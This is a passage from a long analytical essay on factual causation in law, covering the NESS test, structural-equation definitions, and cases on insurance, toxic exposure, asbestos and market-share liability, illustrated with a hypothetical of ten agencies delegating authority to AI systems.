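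The disagreement would affect any version of the ten-agency example with unequal agencies. Suppose the treasury's delegation counted as much as six ordinary ones, and only the treasury and a fishing-licence office delegated. Wright would count both delegations as causes, while Puppe would count only the treasury's.

The UK Supreme Court's judgment in the Covid-19 insurance case quotes Wright's fullest defence of tiny contributions. Wright is answering scholars who say that a teaspoon of water added to a flooding river is too trivial to be a cause. He asks what they would say if a million people had produced the whole flood by adding a teaspoon each. If none of the teaspoons was a cause, the flood would have no cause. He thinks that people resist calling the teaspoon a cause because they are thinking about blame, and he agrees that the law should not usually make such a trivial contributor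 pay. The argument shows that small size alone cannot disqualify a contribution, but it is less decisive about one teaspoon added to a river that was already flooding, because other causes can explain the damage.

Courts rarely have the figures that these calculations need. Wright and Puppe point out that nobody proved that either tricycle in *Corey v. Havener* was enough to frighten the horse by itself, although lawyers often cite it as a case of two sufficient causes. For such cases Wright has a simpler version of the test, in which the causal law lists only necessary conditions, but anything that helped to satisfy one of them was a cause, even if the condition would have been met without it. The contribution must also be consistent with the law's other conditions, which still excludes a fire that arrives after the house has been destroyed. Puppe objects that this no longer applies the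 test to the actual facts of the case. Wright's version is close to Stapleton's proposal to count whatever "contributed", but it at least requires a general law to establish what the factor contributed to.

Omissions add many more causes. Fumerton and Kress describe a railway switchman who fails to pull a switch, so that two trains collide. His failure was necessary to a sufficient set. The collision would also not have happened if Bill Gates had been carefully watching the switchman, or if someone had invented a device to warn the drivers. Strictly, these absences are causes too. Fumerton and Kress do not think this is a serious objection, because it was never realistic to expect a factual test to narrow the field very much. In law, most of the narrowing depends on whose conduct was wrongful and how closely it was connected with the harm.

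Likewise, a legislature that could have banned delegation but did not would be a cause of the loss of control, along with the ten agencies. So would a newspaper that did not investigate the agencies, if an investigation would have stopped them. The fact that a delegation step passes the NESS test is therefore a weak reason for a regulator to concentrate on it.

Wright explains most omissions as failures of a process that would have prevented the harm. For example, braking prevents a crash only if the driver presses the pedal and the brakes work. In the Alabama case of the hired car, neither condition was met. Wright and Puppe once analysed such cases differently, but they now agree that only the omission that first irrevocably guaranteed the process would fail was a cause. That omission was presumably the lack of working brakes, because the car was already unable to stop when the driver failed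 to press the pedal.

### The formal versions

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to make these definitions precise with structural equations, a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each variable in a model represents something that might or might not happen, and an equation gives its value in terms of other variables. In the ten-agency example, let *A*₁ to *A*₁₀ each equal 1 if that agency delegates and 0 if it does not, and let *L* equal 1 if humans lose control. The equation is then:

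*L* = 1 if *A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*₁₀ ≥ 6, and *L* = 0 otherwise.

Beckers treats such equations as Wright's causal laws. In his version, *C* = *c* is a direct NESS cause of *E* = *e* if there are some other conditions, *W* = *w*, such that:

- *C* = *c* and *W* = *w* are both true in the actual case;
- together they guarantee *E* = *e*, whatever values the remaining variables take;
- *W* = *w* does not guarantee it alone.

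For the first agency, *W* can be the delegations of any five others. A more distant event is a cause if a chain of direct NESS causes connects it to the outcome.

Listing the variables in advance also blocks a logical trick that Fumerton and Kress describe. Suppose that a set of conditions, *N*, was sufficient for a fire, and that the owner of the house was wearing a blue shirt. The statement "either the owner was not wearing a blue shirt, or *N*" is true but does not by itself guarantee a fire. If one adds that the owner was wearing a blue shirt, *N* follows, and so does the fire, which makes the shirt a necessary element of a sufficient set. Beckers's version prevents this because a set may contain only values of separate variables, not either-or statements.

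Joseph Halpern and Pearl's definition of 2005, the most influential of those that use structural equations, stays closer to the but-for test. Roughly, *C* is a cause of *E* if one can set some other variables to chosen values so that *E* comes to depend on *C*. To stop almost everything from becoming a cause, *E* must still occur with *C* in place when one makes any or all of those changes, and when one holds other variables at their actual values. In the ten-agency example, one can imagine that four of the agencies did not delegate. The loss then depends on each of the remaining six, and it still occurs if all six delegate, so every agency is a cause. (The number of changes needed is also the basis for a measure of degree of responsibility.)

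NESS and the Halpern–Pearl definition agree about the ten agencies, but Beckers gives an abstract case in which they differ. A lamp with an emergency generator has the same structure. The lamp is lit if the generator is running, or if the mains is working and the switch is on. The generator runs only when the mains fails. Suppose the mains has failed, the switch is on, and the generator is lighting the lamp.

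Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the position of the switch is a cause of the light, because if the mains were working, the generator would stop and the lamp would depend on the switch. Under the NESS test, the switch is not a cause, since the generator is sufficient without it and the switch has no effect while the mains is down. The NESS answer seems better, because the generator's current does not pass through the switch.

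But NESS can also give strange answers. Suppose Suzy decides not to throw a rock at a bottle, and Billy's rock breaks it. If she had thrown, her rock would have broken it first. Because she did not throw, her rock did not get there first, so Billy's rock hit the bottle and the bottle broke. Each step is a direct NESS cause of the next, so Suzy's not throwing is a cause of the bottle breaking, which Beckers considers unacceptable.

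His counterfactual NESS definition adds a condition about the route from cause to effect. An act must be a NESS cause of the outcome by some route, and there must be an alternative to the act that would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome by that route or any part of it. When Suzy doesn't throw, the route from her restraint to the breakage has two steps, whether her rock hits the bottle and whether Billy's does. Her throw would have led to the same breakage through the first step alone, so her restraint was not a cause. When she does throw, her throw is a cause, because not throwing would have led to the breakage only by the longer route that includes Billy's rock.

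Such a condition is useful in cases of replacement, where another actor does the same thing if the first refrains. For example, five agencies might have already delegated, and a supplier might have one more AI system, which it will sell to the tax office or, if the tax office refuses, to the customs office. If the tax office buys it, the purchase is a cause of the loss of control under Beckers's counterfactual version of NESS, although the loss would have happened without it. If the tax office refuses and the customs office buys the system, the refusal is a cause under plain NESS but not under Beckers's version. His version seems right about who caused the loss, but it would not help a risk analyst determine whether blocking the tax office's purchase would have preserved human control. Blocking it would not have, because the customs office would have bought the system instead.

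### In court

Judges have been slower than scholars to adopt NESS. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* (West, 2013) found no sign that American courts were using the test, and found general indifference to it in Scotland. Wright and Puppe list a few American and Australian decisions that they say accepted or relied on the idea, including one from 2009 in which a federal appeal court accepted the test but found that the claimants had not met it. Wright reported in 2021 that acceptance was growing among courts that knew about the test, but he invented the test himself, and the list of decisions is short.

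*Paroline v. United States* (2014) concerned the harm a victim of child sexual abuse suffered from knowing that many people possessed images of the abuse. The U.S. Supreme Court treated each possessor as a cause of that harm. But it also said that conduct is not strictly a cause if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, and it described the alternative tests of causation as a kind of legal fiction.

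*FCA v Arch*, the UK Supreme Court's Covid-19 insurance decision, dealt with far larger numbers. A circle with the policies' usual radius of 25 miles covers almost 2,000 square miles, and about 20 such circles would cover most of England. Even so, the court thought the government would probably have imposed the same national restrictions even if any one circle had been free of the disease. Under the but-for test, very few policyholders could have shown that cases near them had caused their losses.

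The UK Supreme Court adapted an example from Stapleton's work to explain why it rejected that result. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but the judges thought it would be absurd to conclude that nobody's actions had destroyed the bus. Under the NESS test, all 20 people are causes, because each could be the person who brings a group up to the 13 or 14 needed. The ten-agency example has the same structure.

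But the court did not adopt the NESS test. After quoting Wright on teaspoons and floods, it disagreed with him to the extent that he treated causation as purely a question of fact. In the court's view, there is no general answer to whether one of very many contributing events is a cause, because the answer depends on why someone is asking. In an insurance claim, all that matters is which risks the insurer agreed to cover.

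The ruling therefore rested mainly on the contracts. Anyone buying or selling such a policy would know that an outbreak serious enough to close businesses was unlikely to stay inside a 25-mile circle. If the insurers had wanted cases outside the circle to cancel the cover for cases inside it, they should have written that into the policy. The court refused to weigh the two groups of cases against each other, partly because the policies gave no way to decide whether half the cases would have to be inside the circle, or 40 per cent, or 30. It also could not divide the loss between cases, because the closures were a single response to all of them.

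Two of the judges had changed their minds on a similar point. In an earlier dispute, a hurricane had damaged both a New Orleans hotel and the city around it, and the insurer argued that it didn't have to pay for business the hotel would have lost anyway because of the damage to the city. George Leggatt was one of the arbitrators who accepted that argument, and Nicholas Hamblen upheld their decision on appeal in 2010. By 2021 both were on the Supreme Court, where they wrote the main judgment in *Arch*, and the court overruled the 2010 decision.

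The Court of Appeal's 2024 decision about disease on the insured premises extended the reasoning, but it too concerned the meaning of insurance policies, so it does not establish that the same approach applies to negligence. A claimant who sued one of the ten agencies could cite the bus example, but the court would also have to consider fault and responsibility, which the Supreme Court had set aside as irrelevant to an insurance claim.

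## Toxic exposure: when doses add up

Many negligence disputes about small contributions involve disease. Someone breathes dust or fumes from several sources for years and becomes ill long afterwards, when no doctor can say whether any one source was necessary. British courts ask whether the defendant made a material contribution, meaning a more than negligible addition to the process that produced the harm. American courts are more divided, especially over how much asbestos exposure is enough to count.

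### Two sources of dust

The British rule comes from *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956), a decision of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. A foundry worker developed pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, from breathing silica dust. According to the summary in the Privy Council's *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and the employer was not at fault for it. The rest came from swing grinders, and the employer had broken a statutory duty by failing to remove it. One of the Scottish judges who heard the case earlier thought the claim should fail because the hammers were the more probable source of the disease.

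The House of Lords refused to choose between the sources. Particles had gradually built up in the worker's lungs, so Lord Reid concluded that all of the dust had caused the disease. The worker only had to prove that the grinders had added more than a negligible amount, and he won. Lord Keith inferred that without the cumulative effect the worker would not have become ill when he did, but the worker did not have to show that he would have stayed healthy if he had breathed only the hammers' dust. A judge in the House of Lords' later case *McGhee v National Coal Board* pointed out that the grinders' dust was not sufficient by itself.

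Lord Reid's reasoning works only if the sources contribute to the same process. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a hospital negligently gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and the baby developed an eye condition that causes blindness. Excess oxygen can produce that condition, but so can several other things that affect premature babies. The claim failed because the oxygen might not have contributed to the condition at all. Ten delegations that all weaken the same human control resemble the foundry dust. If one agency's AI system had ended human control by itself, and nobody knew which agency's it was, the case would be closer to *Wilsher*.

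### Divisible and indivisible disease

How much a contributor has to pay depends on the kind of disease. Deka Chambers' *Indivisible Injury and the Material Contribution Test* (2023) defines a disease as divisible if its severity depends on the total amount of the agent that caused it. It is indivisible if the amount does not affect its severity once someone has it. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, is divisible. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs, is indivisible, although people who breathe more asbestos are more likely to get it.

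A divisible disease is a graded harm. Suppose a worker has lost 30 per cent of his breathing capacity, 10 per cent to dust from each of three employers. Each employer is a but-for cause of an identifiable loss, and it is natural to make each pay for that loss, just as each of ten farms can be held responsible for its own ten centimetres of the water table. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan (Hull) Ltd* (2000), the Court of Appeal was surprised to find that it had never decided whether one of several parties who exposed a man to asbestos was liable for all of his asbestosis or only for part. English courts now divide the damages where they can. Real figures are rarely as exact as the worker's. When the evidence is imprecise, the courts make their best estimate and allow for the uncertainty in the claimant's favour, as St John's Chambers' *Material contribution* explains.

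An indivisible disease has no such parts. Someone who develops Parkinson's disease after using the same solvent at three workplaces has one disease, not three smaller ones. Courts therefore apply the usual rule for indivisible harms and hold any one contributor liable for the whole. This protects victims who cannot find or sue everyone responsible, but it can make a minor contributor pay for the whole disease. *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, objects that the defendant's liability is the same however little anyone knows about how much it contributed. A court could instead divide the damages according to each defendant's share of the dose, but it would be dividing responsibility rather than the disease, because no part of the disease corresponds to any one share.

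*Bonnington* does not fit this scheme well. Courts now regard pneumoconiosis as a clearly divisible disease, so on modern principles the employer should have paid only for the extra illness that the grinders caused. It paid for everything because its lawyers never argued otherwise. The Cambridge note questions whether the judges of 1956 were thinking of this distinction. If they were not, the case is weak authority for any view about indivisible disease.

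### When nobody knows whether the dose was necessary

In *Williams*, the harmful agent that built up was an infection. Kamal Williams went to a hospital in Bermuda with appendicitis in 2011, and a negligent delay in scanning him put off his operation by at least two hours and twenty minutes. His appendix ruptured, and sepsis injured his heart and lungs, though he recovered. The trial judge awarded him only $2,000, for the extra pain while he waited, because he had not proved that a prompt operation would probably have prevented the injury. Bermuda's appeal court reversed that decision, and the award rose to $60,000. The hospital then appealed to the Privy Council, the final court for some British territories and Commonwealth countries.

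The Privy Council ruled for Williams. His sepsis had developed continuously over about six hours, putting more and more strain on his heart, so the judges inferred that the hospital's delay had contributed to the injury. The foundry worker had breathed both kinds of dust together, while the hospital's part came last, but the judges held that this difference did not matter. The hospital had to pay for the whole injury, although its delay may have accounted for little more than a third of the process. On the trial judge's timings, almost four hours of sepsis could have developed even with proper care, and that might have been enough to do the same damage.

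Judges disagree about whether material contribution is an exception to the but-for test. In *Bailey v Ministry of Defence*, a hospital patient was too weak to clear her airway when she vomited, and she suffered brain damage. Negligent treatment and an inflamed pancreas had both weakened her, and the trial judge could not tell which had contributed more. The Privy Council thought that the case passed the but-for test because her total weakness had caused the harm. That doesn't seem to follow, because even if the harm depended on her being so weak, the inflammation alone might have left her too weak. The English Court of Appeal treats the doctrine as an exception to the test, which seems to describe the courts' practice more accurately.

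ICLR's *Holmes v Poeton Holdings Ltd* (2023) reports a claim by a man who cleaned engineering parts with a solvent for 15 years and later developed Parkinson's disease. The Court of Appeal held that an employer who materially contributes to an indivisible disease can be liable for all of it, even if the disease might have occurred anyway. But Crown Office Chambers' *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023) stresses that a claimant must first prove "generic causation", meaning that the substance can cause the disease. Holmes lost because he could prove neither this nor that the solvent had contributed to his own illness.

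Lord Justice Stuart-Smith used a simplified model to explain the problem. Suppose someone has 100 units of the nerve cells that Parkinson's disease affects, and becomes ill because 70 have been lost. If the solvent damaged or destroyed 35 units, a court could easily find a material contribution. If it damaged only one, the answer is less obvious. In Holmes's case, nobody could say whether the solvent had damaged none, all 70 or some number in between.

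The Cambridge note objects that nobody can identify which unit triggered the disease, so it makes no difference whether the solvent destroyed one unit or 69. The objection is unconvincing for the model as Stuart-Smith describes it. If 70 losses are needed and exactly 70 have occurred, each was necessary, and the last contributed no more than the first. The objection is stronger for a disease that starts with a single event, such as damage to one cell, because the source of most of the dose might not have caused that event.

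The case of the ten agencies is like that of a patient who has lost more nerve cells than it takes to cause the disease. The Court of Appeal expressly left such overdetermined cases undecided, but a 2025 decision suggests how a court might decide one. In *Misa Zgonec-Rozej & Ors v Dr Stephen Pereira*, the family of a barrister who had died while a psychiatric inpatient sued one of his doctors. The trial judge found that the doctor had been negligent in several ways but that better care would probably not have prevented the death. The family argued that the failures had still contributed to it. The Court of Appeal held that material contribution does not arise when the evidence is good enough to answer the but-for question, whichever side the answer favours.

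On that approach, the doctrine helps a claimant who cannot find out whether the defendant's conduct was necessary, but not one who knows that it was not. Each of the ten agencies could defeat a claim by proving that the other nine delegations were enough. If nobody knew where the threshold was, the but-for question might have no answer, and each agency might be liable for the entire loss. It seems odd that the agencies should be safer from liability when everyone can see that together they delegated more than enough.

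### Does every exposure to asbestos count?

American asbestos claims often involve dozens of defendants. In *Lohrmann v. Pittsburgh Corning* (1986), a federal appeal court applied a test of frequency, regularity and proximity, which required the claimant to show regular exposure to the defendant's product, over an extended period, near where he actually worked. Former colleagues can often provide this evidence by describing where people worked and what they handled, but it does not establish how much asbestos anyone inhaled.

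In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), California's supreme court accepted that nobody can trace the path of a particular asbestos fibre, in a passage that the Texas Supreme Court quoted in *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific Corp* (2014). The California court therefore required a claimant with cancer to provide medical evidence that the defendant's product had been a substantial factor in the total dose, and hence in the risk of the disease. It did not require a figure for the dose.

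The Supreme Court of Texas demanded more proof in *Borg-Warner v. Flores* (2007). A jury had attributed 37 per cent of the causation of a brake mechanic's asbestosis to one maker of brake pads. The court found the evidence insufficient because it did not show how much asbestos the mechanic had inhaled or what percentage came from that company's pads. Proof of the frequency, regularity and proximity of exposure was necessary but not enough. A claimant also needed evidence of the approximate dose from the particular defendant's product, and evidence that this dose was a substantial factor in causing the disease.

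The court reasoned in part that most harmful chemicals have a threshold, so a claimant should show exposure above it. That test works for a single source, but when there are several, a dose far below the threshold can still help push the total over it, just as one of ten delegations to AI does. The *Restatement Third* extends its idea of causal sets to such doses in a comment that the Texas judges quoted in *Bostic*.

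*Bostic* concerned the every-exposure theory, which counts any exposure above the background level as a cause. Timothy Bostic was diagnosed with mesothelioma at 40 and died in 2003. As a boy he had helped his father mix and sand drywall compound, much of which, his father said, was made by Georgia-Pacific. He later spent three summers cutting asbestos cloth at a glass factory. His family sued 40 companies, and the family's experts testified that "each and every exposure" had caused the disease. The jury assigned 75 per cent of the causation to Georgia-Pacific, and the trial court awarded about $11.6 million.

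The theory is close to Lord Reid's reasoning about silica. If the total dose caused the disease, every part of the dose was part of the cause. Bostic's experts added that nobody has found a level of asbestos that is safe for everyone. The Texas Supreme Court replied that failing to find a safe level doesn't prove that a particular dose did harm. It also criticized the theory's exception for background asbestos, which everyone breathes in amounts that vary from place to place. Under the theory, a background dose of 20 would not count as a cause of cancer, but a company that added 2 to a background dose of 5 would be liable.

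This is a good objection to the experts' version of the theory. A more consistent version would count the background fibres as causes too, even though nobody is liable for them. The court also argued, following Pennsylvania's supreme court, that an expert cannot call one fibre among millions "substantially causative" while admitting that the disease depends on the dose. This argument is weaker. If a disease depends on the total dose, every fibre may well contribute a little to it, so the contradiction comes from the word "substantially".

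The Texas judges did not require Bostic's family to prove that he would have stayed well without Georgia-Pacific's product, because they thought this was often impossible when someone had breathed asbestos from many sources. But they did require an estimate of the dose and, without direct proof of causation, reliable scientific evidence that the dose had more than doubled his risk. The family lost the award because they had no estimate, and the studies their experts cited were mostly of people who worked with asbestos for a living rather than a boy who helped his father now and then.

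Whether a product doubled a risk depends on the baseline. The court imagined a product that more than doubles someone's risk while another source multiplies it by 10,000, and said a jury could decide that the product was not a substantial factor. The product has doubled the risk compared with no exposure, but if the two risks simply add, it has raised the risk by only about 0.01 per cent compared with exposure to the other source alone. A claimant in Texas may therefore have to show that the increase was large enough on both comparisons.

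Justice Lehrmann, dissenting in the Texas Supreme Court, objected that the majority had confused one way of proving causation with the meaning of a substantial factor. In her view, the family had direct scientific evidence that asbestos caused the disease, so they did not need to satisfy the doubling rule. The majority considered its requirements reasonable partly because researchers had studied asbestos for decades and millions of people had breathed it. There is no comparable record of societies handing authority to AI systems, so a similar rule would probably excuse every agency that handed over authority, however much it had contributed to the harm.

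### How small is too small?

English judges have declined to put a number on "negligible", and what counts as negligible can depend heavily on what they measure. *Alexander Johnstone v Fawcett's Garage (Newbury) Limited* (Court of Appeal, 2025) concerned Elaine Johnstone, who worked in a garage's office from 1982 to 1989 and died of mesothelioma in 2019. In a workshop across the yard, a mechanic had used compressed air to blow asbestos dust out of brakes. Under a special rule for mesothelioma in English law, a claimant only has to show that the employer materially increased the risk, but the court still had to decide how small an increase was too small to count.

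The trial judge accepted a very low estimate of the dust that Johnstone had breathed at work. Even on that estimate, the job added between 2 and 4.3 per cent to the asbestos she would have breathed elsewhere during her life, and her husband argued that her risk had risen in proportion. The garage's toxicologist estimated the risk directly. Brake linings contained chrysotile, which is much less dangerous than the other main types of asbestos, and he calculated that the job had added 0.022 deaths per 100,000 people to a background risk of 50 per 100,000, an increase of about 0.04 per cent. The judge put the increase at 0.1 per cent or less and dismissed the claim, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision. The Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2025, according to *Supreme Court refuses permission to appeal in key mesothelioma case* (2025) by Weightmans, the firm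 that defended the garage.

The two methods' results differed by a factor of up to about 100, and neither method is very reliable. The husband's method ignored the type of asbestos. The toxicologist's method relied on studies of people who had breathed 100 to 1,000 times as much, and the husband's statistician said that such extrapolation could produce "pretty much any answer you wanted". With the figures most favourable to the husband at each step, even the direct method gave an increase of 2.2 per cent.

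The garage also argued that a risk could be too small to count in absolute terms, if a doctor would tell the patient not to worry about it. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument with an example. Suppose someone's background risk of mesothelioma is 0.1 in 100,000 and an employer adds another 0.9 in 100,000. Doctors might still call the total insignificant, but if that person develops the disease, the employer's asbestos is much more likely to be the cause. The court therefore compared the risk the employer added with the risk from other sources. The *Restatement Third* sets a similar limit with its exception for trivial contributors.

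Some limits on which doses count are plainly about causation. Asbestos inhaled after the first malignant cell formed did not cause the cancer, whatever the amount, and neither did a tiny dose if the body can clear it completely. These limits do not depend on how much asbestos other companies supplied. A rule that excuses a dose because other doses were larger needs a different justification, since a fibre does not usually become less harmful when there are more fibres around it.

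The justification for excusing a small contributor depends on how the disease develops. If it results from accumulation, as with the foundry worker's silica, even a small dose contributed to the total, and the reason for excusing the contributor is fairness. The Texas judges quoted a view of this kind, that it is unjust to hold a company liable for a minimal exposure when others were responsible for much more. If a disease can start with one or a few fibres, the relative size of a dose is also evidence about causation, because a company that supplied one fibre in 10,000 probably did not supply a fibre that started the disease. Scientists do not fully understand which description fits mesothelioma. They think a cell goes through six or seven mutations before it becomes malignant, and that asbestos may play a part in each.

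A limit based on relative size also runs into Wright's problem of the million teaspoons. If the 40 companies that Bostic's family sued had supplied equal amounts of asbestos, each would have been responsible for 2.5 per cent of the dose, and a minimum of 3 per cent would have excused them all. Each of the ten agencies supplies a tenth of the delegated authority, which is not negligible. But if a thousand small offices had handed over the same authority between them, each could truthfully say that its share was trivial compared with the rest.

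## Toxic exposure: liability for raising a risk

The foundry worker in *Bonnington* had breathed dust from two sources, and both had helped to damage his lungs. In other cases, one source may have done all the harm, and nobody can tell which. The simplest example is *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case in CALI's casebook. Two men hunting quail fired at the same bird, toward a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The pellet came from only one of the guns, and since each man was equally likely to have fired it, the victim could not show that either probably had. The court held both liable, since otherwise two careless men would have escaped liability just because the victim could not prove which of them had hit him.

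One shot caused the injury and the other did not, so this is not overdetermination, and the but-for test would give the right answer if anyone knew the facts. When nobody can prove who caused a harm, courts have had to decide whether raising the risk of it is enough for liability and, if so, whether the person who raised the risk should pay for all of the harm.

### From brick dust to asbestos

The English rule began with a Scottish case, *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), decided by the House of Lords. A labourer who normally emptied pipe kilns moved to hotter, dustier brick kilns and developed dermatitis within days. His employer was not at fault for the dust, but it should have provided showers. Without them, he cycled home caked in sweat and grime. The doctors agreed that washing would have reduced the risk of dermatitis, but they could not say that it would probably have prevented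 it.

Lord Reid thought the disease might start in two ways. Small abrasions might accumulate until they caused it, and the ride home would then have contributed by adding to them, as in the foundry dust case. Or the disease might start at a single abrasion. The ride would then only have added places where it could start, and it might already have started in the kiln. He leaned towards accumulation but did not think anyone had proved it. He allowed the claim anyway, because from a "broad and practical" viewpoint he saw no substantial difference between materially increasing the risk of an injury and materially contributing to it.

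There is a difference, however, because if the disease started at one abrasion in the kiln, the lack of showers contributed nothing. Lord Wilberforce was more open about this, calling the inference of a contribution "something of a fiction" since the medical expert had declined to make it. He relied instead on policy, arguing that an employer who wrongly creates a risk should bear the loss when the injury it risked occurs and nobody can separate the causes. Lord Simon added that employers could otherwise ignore with impunity their duty to provide showers.

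Thirty years later the House of Lords extended this reasoning to mesothelioma in three joined appeals, *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), which Lord Phillips describes in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Each victim had worked for several employers who had negligently exposed him to asbestos. Medical experts thought that one fibre, a few fibres or many might have caused the cancer, and considered none of these more probable than the others. Any one employer might therefore have caused all of the disease or none of it. The Court of Appeal had rejected the claims, but the House of Lords held that an employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham pointed out that an employer could otherwise escape every such claim by hiring only people who had already breathed too much asbestos elsewhere.

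The rule applies only if the possible causes work in substantially the same way, which still excludes cases like the premature baby's in *Wilsher*. If a single agency's AI system had ended human control and nobody knew whose it was, a claim under *Fairchild* would depend on how alike the ten systems were and whether they threatened human control in the same way.

### Paying for a share of the risk

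*Fairchild* left open how much each employer should pay. The House of Lords took up that question in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). A man who died of mesothelioma had breathed asbestos for six weeks at one company, for about six months at another, and for at least three short periods as a self-employed plasterer. The first company was insolvent. The lower courts had held the second company liable for the full damages, less 20 per cent for the man's own carelessness.

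The House of Lords decided by a majority that the employer should pay only for its share of the risk. Mesothelioma is indivisible, but Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the employer was liable for creating a risk, and that risks can be divided without limit, just as someone who buys a whole book of raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning than someone who buys one. Lord Scott added that once a victim had the disease, the percentages of risk from all the periods of exposure would total 100. Lord Hoffmann also thought this fairer because the employer may not have caused the disease, whereas someone who has certainly caused a harm has no reason to pay less because others caused it too.

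The raffle analogy works only if exactly one ticket wins. That fits the theory that a single fibre triggers the cancer, but Lord Phillips wrote in 2011 that scientists had discredited this theory. If fibres from several employers acted together, more than one employer caused the disease, and their individual probabilities of having caused it can total more than 100 per cent. Dividing damages by share of exposure may still be reasonable, but those shares are then not the probabilities that Lord Hoffmann had in mind.

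*Barker* also moved the cost of insolvency from employers to victims. In one of the appeals decided with it, two insolvent companies accounted for 83 per cent of the time a man was exposed to asbestos, so his family stood to recover about a sixth of the damages. Parliament reversed this result the same year. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, anyone liable for exposing a mesothelioma victim to asbestos must pay for the whole of the damage, and can then claim contributions from others who are responsible. Courts normally base those contributions on the lengths of the periods of exposure, so the shares of risk now affect only how employers and their insurers divide the damages among themselves.

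Section 3 applies only to mesothelioma. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors* (2016), a Court of Appeal case, the family of a man who had died of lung cancer sued six former employers. Together, the six had supplied 35.2 per cent of the asbestos he breathed, and each had supplied between 2.5 and 10.1 per cent. Everyone agreed that asbestos had caused the cancer, because his total exposure had multiplied the risk more than fivefold, but they disagreed about whose asbestos was responsible. The family argued that every employer's fibres had contributed to the disease, as in *Bonnington*, which would have brought £175,000. The court held that the evidence showed only that each employer had raised the risk, so the family received 35.2 per cent of that sum, £61,600.

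Lord Phillips had suggested otherwise in *Sienkiewicz*. He gave lung cancer from smoking as an example of a disease caused by a cumulative dose, and he thought that anyone who wrongly contributed to such a disease should pay in full. The judges in *Heneghan* accepted that more asbestos means more risk, but not that every fibre plays a part in the disease. The biology was uncertain, and the family's damages differed by £113,400 depending on which view a court took. Hansard's *Asbestos-related Lung Cancer* (2026) records a debate in which an MP, Douglas McAllister, asked the government to extend section 3 to lung cancer. He said that victims in 33 documented cases over seven years had lost a total of just under £900,000. The minister agreed to meet him but had no immediate plans to review the law.

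### Market shares

American courts had already divided liability by probability in cases about DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to pregnant women and that injured some of their daughters decades later. About 300 companies had sold it over 24 years, and a daughter could rarely find out whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court allowed the daughters to recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. New York's highest court adopted a similar rule in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989).

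Suppose 1,000 women each suffered $100,000 of harm from equally dangerous pills made by three companies. Company A had 60 per cent of the market, B had 30 per cent and C had 10 per cent. If courts held liable only the company that had probably made each woman's pills, A would pay the full $100 million, although it caused only about $60 million of the harm, and the others would pay nothing. Under market-share liability, A pays each woman $60,000, B pays $30,000 and C pays $10,000. Each company's total then roughly matches the harm it caused, although nobody knows which company harmed which woman.

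If C is bankrupt, each woman receives only $90,000, because New York's court refused to increase the other companies' shares to cover C's. It also refused to excuse a company that could prove it had not made a particular woman's pills, whereas *Sindell* allowed that defence. This second rule seems harsh in a single case, but it makes sense over many cases because it stops a company from paying less than the harm it caused. If A could escape 100 of the claims and still paid 60 per cent of the other 900, it would pay $54 million for $60 million of harm.

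Courts very rarely use market-share liability, according to CALI's casebook, and Lord Hoffmann thought that market shares themselves did not apply to asbestos. The method would be even less useful for the loss of human control, because its main attraction is that errors cancel out over many similar victims, and humans would lose control of their society only once.

### When a risk has doubled

Enid Costello, the victim in *Sienkiewicz*, worked at a factory from 1966 to 1984 and breathed a little asbestos as she moved around it. The trial judge estimated that asbestos in the general air gave her a mesothelioma risk of 24 in a million, and that her job raised it to 28.39 in a million, an increase of 18 per cent. He dismissed the claim because the job had not doubled her risk.

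The doubling rule starts from the relative risk, *RR*, which is the risk with an exposure divided by the risk without it. The attributable fraction is the proportion of cases among exposed people that would disappear if one removed the exposure:

attributable fraction = (*RR* − 1) / *RR*

When *RR* is above 2, more than half the cases among exposed people are extra ones, so a court can say that the exposure probably caused any given case. Costello's *RR* was about 1.18, so about 15 per cent of the cases were extra. Out of every 28.39 cases among people like her, 24 would have occurred without the job.

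The UK Supreme Court nevertheless ruled for her daughter. It applied the *Fairchild* rule even though there was only one negligent employer and the rest of the asbestos had come from the environment. The 18 per cent increase was large enough to be material, unlike the increase of 0.1 per cent or less in the later case about the garage's office worker. Under section 3, the employer had to pay in full.

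Lord Phillips raised what he called a conundrum, which was why judges who trust exposure figures enough to divide damages should not also use them to decide who caused the disease. If they did, an employer responsible for more than half the exposure would be liable, and the others would not. He answered that the data were too weak, because they came mostly from people with heavy exposure and the timing of exposure might matter as well as the amount. He also discussed an old example in which an unidentified taxi knocks somebody down in a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one. It would be rash to blame the blue company merely because it owns 75 per cent of the taxis, since the yellow one might have a much worse driver. Even with perfect data, he thought it would be unfair for four negligent employers to escape liability because each had only a 25 per cent chance of having caused the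 disease.

In *McGhee*, Lord Salmon had given a different example of how arbitrary a cut-off can be. Suppose that 52 per cent of workers get dermatitis when they have showers and 90 per cent when they do not. Showers would then prevent 38 of every 90 cases, or 42 per cent. Because this is less than half, no worker could prove that a shower would probably have saved him, and the employer would pay for none of the 38. Salmon added that if the first figure were 48 per cent, the employer would be liable even if the second were only 60. Here he confused the chance that a worker with showers would stay well, which is 52 per cent, with the chance that a shower would have saved a worker who fell ill without one. That chance is only 20 per cent, because 48 of every 60 such workers would have fallen ill anyway.

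### Why the fraction can be too low

That calculation treats the attributable fraction as the probability that the exposure caused a particular person's illness. Greenland and Robins (1988) observed in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* that people have interpreted it this way for lawsuits, but argued that the two are not generally the same.

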